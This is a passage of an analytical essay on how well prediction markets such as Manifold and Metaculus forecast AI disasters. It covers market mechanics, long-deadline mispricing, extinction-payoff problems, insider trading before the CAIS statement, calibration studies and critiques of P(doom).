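Large errors are also profitable to correct. In the small pool, someone who still believes the probability is 50% can bring the price back to 50% by paying Ṁ50 for 150 No shares, which they would value at Ṁ75. In the larger pool, undoing the bet costs Ṁ91 for an expected profit of less than Ṁ5. Manifold's *Calibration* makes a similar argument and cites a paper by the economist Robin Hanson in which a manipulator can make a market more accurate. But someone still has to notice the error and care about it.

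These examples set p, the weight in Manifold's formula, to one half. Simple Yes/No markets can use other values, and Eliza, a Manifold user, gives the price formula for them in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025):

p × n / (p × n + (1 − p) × y).

The weight p makes the most difference for unlikely events. If a creator opened a market at 10% with Ṁ1,000 under the simple rule, the pool could use 1,000 Yes shares but only 111 No shares, leaving 889 No shares unused. With p set to 0.1, the pool can use all 1,000 of each. A Ṁ50 bet on Yes then moves the price from 10% to about 15%, compared with 19% under the simple rule.

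Markets with several options, such as Eterevsky's, don't get this benefit, because Manifold fixes their p at one half. Adding liquidity to them later is wasteful. In Eliza's example, with options at 80%, 10% and 10%, a deposit of Ṁ1,000 raises the pool's value by only Ṁ377, although total deposits rise by the full Ṁ1,000. Prices in Eterevsky's market may therefore be easier to move than its pool of about Ṁ2,500 suggests.

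### Why errors can last for years

Suppose a market that closes in 14 years is at 15%, and a trader thinks the true chance is 5%. A No share costs Ṁ0.85 and is worth Ṁ0.95 on average, a gain of about 12%. Over 14 years, that comes to

(0.95 / 0.85)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 0.8% a year.

Active traders can earn far higher returns elsewhere. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one trader reported making about Ṁ4,000 a month on a net worth of roughly Ṁ121,000, or more than 3% a month.

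Even a trader who would be happy with 5% a year should leave the 15% price alone. They would buy No only if the Yes price were above

1 − 0.95 / 1.05^14 ≈ 52%,

and they would buy Yes only below 0.05 / 1.05^14, or about 2.5%. Any price between the two could last. Because this range is so lopsided, a distant and unlikely disaster can stay far too expensive but only slightly too cheap.

The problem is smaller when the deadline is nearer or the pricing error is larger. In October 2025, Eterevsky's market stood at 71%, with a deadline at the end of 2030. A trader who thought 50% was right could have expected to earn about 11% a year by buying No shares.

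Manifold's loans partly offset the drawback of tying up a stake in a long market. According to the April 2026 FAQ, users can borrow 1–3% of the value of their positions each day without interest, so a trader might get most of a 14-year stake back within a few months. However, a trader's total loans cannot exceed their own equity, and loans on any one market cannot exceed 5% of that equity. Traders who reach the overall limit have a reason to prefer short markets again. Manifold also lends only against markets with more than ten traders, which excludes the rogue-AI market, with eight, and the market based on the MIT definition, with six.

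Paying subscribers can take out larger loans at 0.03% a day. This compounds to about 11.6% a year, far too much to finance a bet that earns 0.8%.

In January 2026, Manifold also paid 5% annual interest on open positions, but soon stopped because users were creating fake markets to collect it. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that interest is a better remedy than loans because a loan never covers the full cost of a bet, whereas interest compensates traders for waiting. Kalshi pays interest on customers' money, including money in open bets, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, but it has no contract on AI disasters.

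### Bets on extinction

ScroogeMcDuck observed that nobody can collect on a correct bet that everyone will die. A No share pays Ṁ1 in every future where its owner can collect. Someone who cares only about mana should therefore buy No at almost any price, even if they think extinction is 90% likely.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. It resolves N/A in 2027, so traders bet on how the price will change rather than on the outcome. Someone who buys Yes at 13% and sells at 20% can bet the extra mana in other markets until then. Manifold takes back that mana when the market resolves N/A, so the trader keeps only what they won with it elsewhere.

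The outcome never settles the price in this design, so self-interested traders have to guess what later traders will pay. The price is informative only if enough people bet what they really believe. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists another market whose title gives the price of Yudkowsky's "AI doom market", apparently this one, as 21% in September 2023. By early 2025 Yudkowsky's market was at 13%, while an ordinary market on the same question, by the user Martin Randall, was at 5%. Randall's price may be lower because Yes buyers there had no way to profit from a correct belief, or Yudkowsky's market may have attracted more pessimists.

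Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. Econlib (2017) published the terms of a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan would pay Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Without interest, the bet favours Yudkowsky if the chance of doom is above 50%. But it is also a 13-year loan. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the break-even chance would be

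1 − (100 × 1.02^13) / 200 ≈ 35%,

and at 5.5% it would be about zero. The bet therefore reveals little about either man's exact probability. It also depends on Caplan trusting Yudkowsky to pay, which would be difficult to arrange among thousands of strangers.

The payoff problem also affects markets on disasters that fall short of extinction. In a comment on the market about the death of 5% of humanity, Yudkowsky pointed out that the market covers only cases "without disrupting Manifold settlement". Suppose a trader gives a 10% chance to extinction and a 2% chance to a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves Manifold running. Their total for at least a billion deaths is 12%, but they can collect only if humanity survives, and in those futures the chance that a Yes share pays out is 2 / 90, or about 2%. ScroogeMcDuck's 7% for a billion deaths could therefore be lower than what traders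 believe, although the long wait until 2040 could make it higher.

Metaculus has a milder version of the same problem, because nobody will receive a score after extinction. Someone apparently from Metaculus wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the site still encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on such questions.

### Creators who judge their own markets

Traders would survive a smaller disaster and could collect their winnings, but on Manifold the market's creator decides who wins. Suppose a trader sees a 5% chance of a clear AI disaster and a 20% chance of only a disputable one. To that trader, a Yes share is worth Ṁ0.05 if the creator would reject all disputable incidents and Ṁ0.25 if the creator would accept them, so most of the price depends on the creator's judgment.

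If a creator who had also bet made a defensible decision that happened to be profitable, moderators would find it hard to prove abuse.

Metaculus administrators decide how questions resolve. For questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can instead appoint a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to decide. Administrators can clarify a question while it is open, but they try not to change its meaning after people have forecast on it. That makes the vague exclusion for human negligence hard to fix in the two malfunction questions, which have been open for years.

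### Trading on private knowledge

Sometimes a few traders already know the answer. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 20 May, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew about the statement, opened markets on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

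Other traders quickly bet the May market down from 50% to 10%. A user who worked on AI kept buying Yes. The pool was so small that bets of around Ṁ300 caused visible spikes, which other traders pushed back down.

CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because a leak could spoil its plans for the press. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets for such reasons, and Quinesweeper's attempts to make the market less visible only attracted attention. More people with inside knowledge bought Yes. A few of them agreed not to push the price above 55% so that they could keep buying at a low price. Many jokes in the comments also convinced some users that the price meant nothing.

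One of Manifold's top forecasters was 95% sure that someone was trading on inside information, but the day before the statement was released, still thought a May release was only 55% likely. This forecaster lost a large amount of mana on No shares. Katja Grace, a researcher who had signed the statement, waited until it was public on 30 May and then bought Yes shares, raising the price from 59% to 92%.

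The market gave some outsiders an early warning. But insiders had deliberately held down the price, so it implied a far lower probability than the best-informed traders believed.

The same could happen in a market on AI incidents if an engineer knew about a failure the company had not announced. The first sign might be a single large purchase of Yes shares. In a market with 20 traders, nobody could tell whether the buyer had inside knowledge or was a newcomer acting on a whim.

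### What studies of accuracy have found

Manifold reported an overall Brier score of 0.174 in December 2025. It also found that calibration stops improving once a market has between 10 and 20 traders, and it quoted a study according to which 16 are enough for good predictions. By that standard, Eterevsky's market has more than enough traders, with 71, but the market on Carlini's question has far too few, with three. However, Manifold had not yet analysed the effect of liquidity, and the trader counts include people who placed one bet years ago and never came back.

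A 2026 analysis, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, looked at trading volume and the length of the forecast. Its author had an AI model collect Manifold's resolved Yes/No markets, then compared the outcomes with prices three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before resolution. The author dropped about a third of the markets because they had fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week.

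On average, prices were about 8 percentage points too high early in a market's life, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point near the end. Accuracy improved with volume up to about Ṁ10,000, and the first Ṁ1,000 brought most of the improvement. The MIT, rogue-AI and Carlini markets had all traded less than that.

The analysis also calculated a skill score,

1 − Brier score / (b × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of markets in a group that resolved Yes. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who answers b every time scores 0. For markets that took about a year to resolve, early prices scored close to 0. These are the scores for some of the topics:

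| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved Yes | Early skill | Midpoint skill | Late skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| AI in general | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Wars | 1,191 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

On AI safety questions, the average squared error of early prices was only 11% lower than that of answering 24% every time. Forecasts for 2032 or 2040 are still at an early stage, so the early-price results are the most relevant to them.

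These results are provisional. A reader pointed out that the author had chosen markets using information nobody had when the forecasts were made, such as how long a market would last. If an event happens within days, its market often resolves Yes immediately, so dropping short markets could remove many Yes outcomes and make the remaining prices look too high. The author agreed and decided to return the post to draft. The sample also included more than 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved Yes.

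Older evidence from real-money trading suggests a different pattern, in which accuracy depends on how soon a market expires. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction exchange. According to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, they found that prices were well calibrated shortly before expiry but off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points more than 100 days ahead. Contracts on unlikely events were overpriced and those on likely events underpriced, as one would expect if traders avoid tying up money in distant markets.

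If the findings of both studies hold for AI disasters, a price of 15% for a distant deadline is probably too high. Eterevsky's 71% for 2030 would be too high if it had the average Manifold error, but too low if it followed the Intrade pattern.

The Asterisk analysis of 5,703 resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket found that higher volume went with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but it found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. It suggests that popular topics may attract less informed traders, or that a few people account for most of the volume.

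### Evidence on rare events

The evidence on rare events is mostly anecdotal, and not all of it suggests that prices are too high. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid cases, with an average volume of about $8,000. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level by late December, which they did.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 was also a surprise. In a discussion of *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, a commenter noticed that Metaculus's worst forecast seemed to be on whether FTX would default. Manifold counts the same scandal as a success because, a month before any news of fraud, its traders gave a 5–10% chance that FTX's founder would be convicted of a felony. That was better than ignoring the possibility, but it still implied that a conviction was very unlikely.

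Average Brier scores show little about which platform forecasts rare events better. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected score only 0.0016 worse than one who says 1%, because the expected penalty is the square of the 0.04 gap. Yet for a disaster that would kill a million people, the 5% forecast implies 50,000 expected deaths and the 1% forecast implies 10,000.

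How calibration is checked also matters more near zero. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* examined 7,661 resolved markets and concluded that prices were well calibrated at the extremes. A commenter objected that the analysis should have compared outcomes with the average price in each group of markets. If most of the markets between 0% and 10% were at 1%, about 1% of them should resolve Yes, so comparing them with the 5% midpoint would make accurate prices look wrong.

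### Why a good average is not enough

A platform can look well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about AI disasters. Suppose it has 100 resolved questions with forecasts of 80%. Of these, 95 are about ordinary subjects, and 76 of them resolve Yes, which matches the forecast. The other five are about AI disasters whose true chance was 20%, and one resolves Yes. The platform's calibration chart would show 77 Yes outcomes out of 100, close to the 80% forecast.

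Manifold is less than ten years old, so no forecast made there ten years ahead has been tested yet. Its record comes from shorter questions, often about politics or sport, where traders can learn from many similar past events. The AI disaster questions that have ended so far add little to that record, since they resolved No and most had the same deadline.

The time at which a platform measures its forecasts can also improve its score. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, two people found Brier scores of 0.126 and 0.092 for roughly the same Metaculus questions. One had averaged over the whole life of each question, while the other had apparently left the track-record page on its default setting. Late forecasts tend to score much better than early ones, as they did on the cyberattack questions, so timing may partly explain why Polymarket's average of 0.025 in the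 study of 7,661 markets is so much better than Manifold's 0.174.

Forecasts about AI disasters also tend to be wrong together. If AI progress stalled, nearly all the high forecasts would be too high, and if one AI-designed pandemic killed millions, several low forecasts would score poorly at once. Averaging partly cancels errors on unrelated questions, but it would not cancel these shared errors.

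### What thin forecasts are still good for

Anyone who sets insurance premiums or safety budgets has to assume some probability of an AI disaster, even if they never write it down. Vague worries can contradict each other for years without anyone noticing, whereas a thin market at least provides a number that others can examine. ScroogeMcDuck's traders contradicted themselves about the chances of 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and readers could see the mistake only because the prices were public.

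A change in a forecast can also alert people to news. The Asterisk analysis describes how its writer learned about Covid from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left them stranded. It also found that real-money markets are useful for following risks already in the news, but found no sign that they detect new ones. A story usually has to be large before it attracts enough traders.

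A price change in a thin market is worth taking seriously if other markets move the same way, or if the new price holds after people have had time to bet against it. A jump from 25% to 40% after one purchase is a reason to look for news, but not yet evidence of an incident.

Metaculus avoids the problem of locked-up money because its users stake none, even on a forecast for 2032. They still wait years for their score, but they don't have to give up other bets. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions that appeared on both sites. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084, against 0.107 for Manifold, and did better on 48 of the questions. This is weak evidence for Metaculus's method, because the questions were not a random sample and Metaculus had many more forecasters on average.

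### The critics of P(doom)

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. People in the AI industry call such a number P(doom), for "probability of doom". Writers who think these numbers are meaningless criticized his estimate.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This works badly for extinction because nobody would be left to check the prediction, but that objection does not apply to questions about 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Harford accepts that people can observe such smaller losses, and that these losses might reveal something about larger risks.

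Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The chance of dying in a plane crash can be estimated from a century of aviation records, but there is no record of AI extinctions. This objection partly applies to mid-sized disasters too. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 entries, which might help forecast next year's number of small incidents. It doesn't provide a count of AI malfunctions that killed 100 people, so forecasters have to extrapolate from smaller events or borrow a pattern from wars and epidemics.

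Shendruk also argues that combining many baseless guesses only produces another baseless number. The Metaculus median for 1,000 deaths is open to this criticism, because its 41 forecasters may all have relied on the same few articles. A track record could eventually answer the criticism. If a group's probabilities matched how often events happened across many similar questions, its members would evidently know something, even if they couldn't explain their method. No such track record exists yet for large AI disasters.

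According to Shendruk, people trust an expert's P(doom) because of the expert's reputation. Reputation matters less on Metaculus and Manifold, where most participants are little known outside the site and anyone can bet or forecast against them. But both critics also worry that talk of doom distracts people from other dangers. A headline about an "80% chance of an AI disaster" could distract them in the same way if it left out the $1 billion threshold.

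Harford's most difficult objection for these questions is that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He gives the example of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A forecast of an 80% chance of an AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage has the same weakness. The malfunction could be a trading error that kills nobody or a medical system failure that kills hundreds, and a hospital would prepare very differently for the two. ProjectVictory's list, which priced medical systems, vehicles and weapons separately, would have been more useful to the hospital, although it was thinly traded and covered much smaller incidents.
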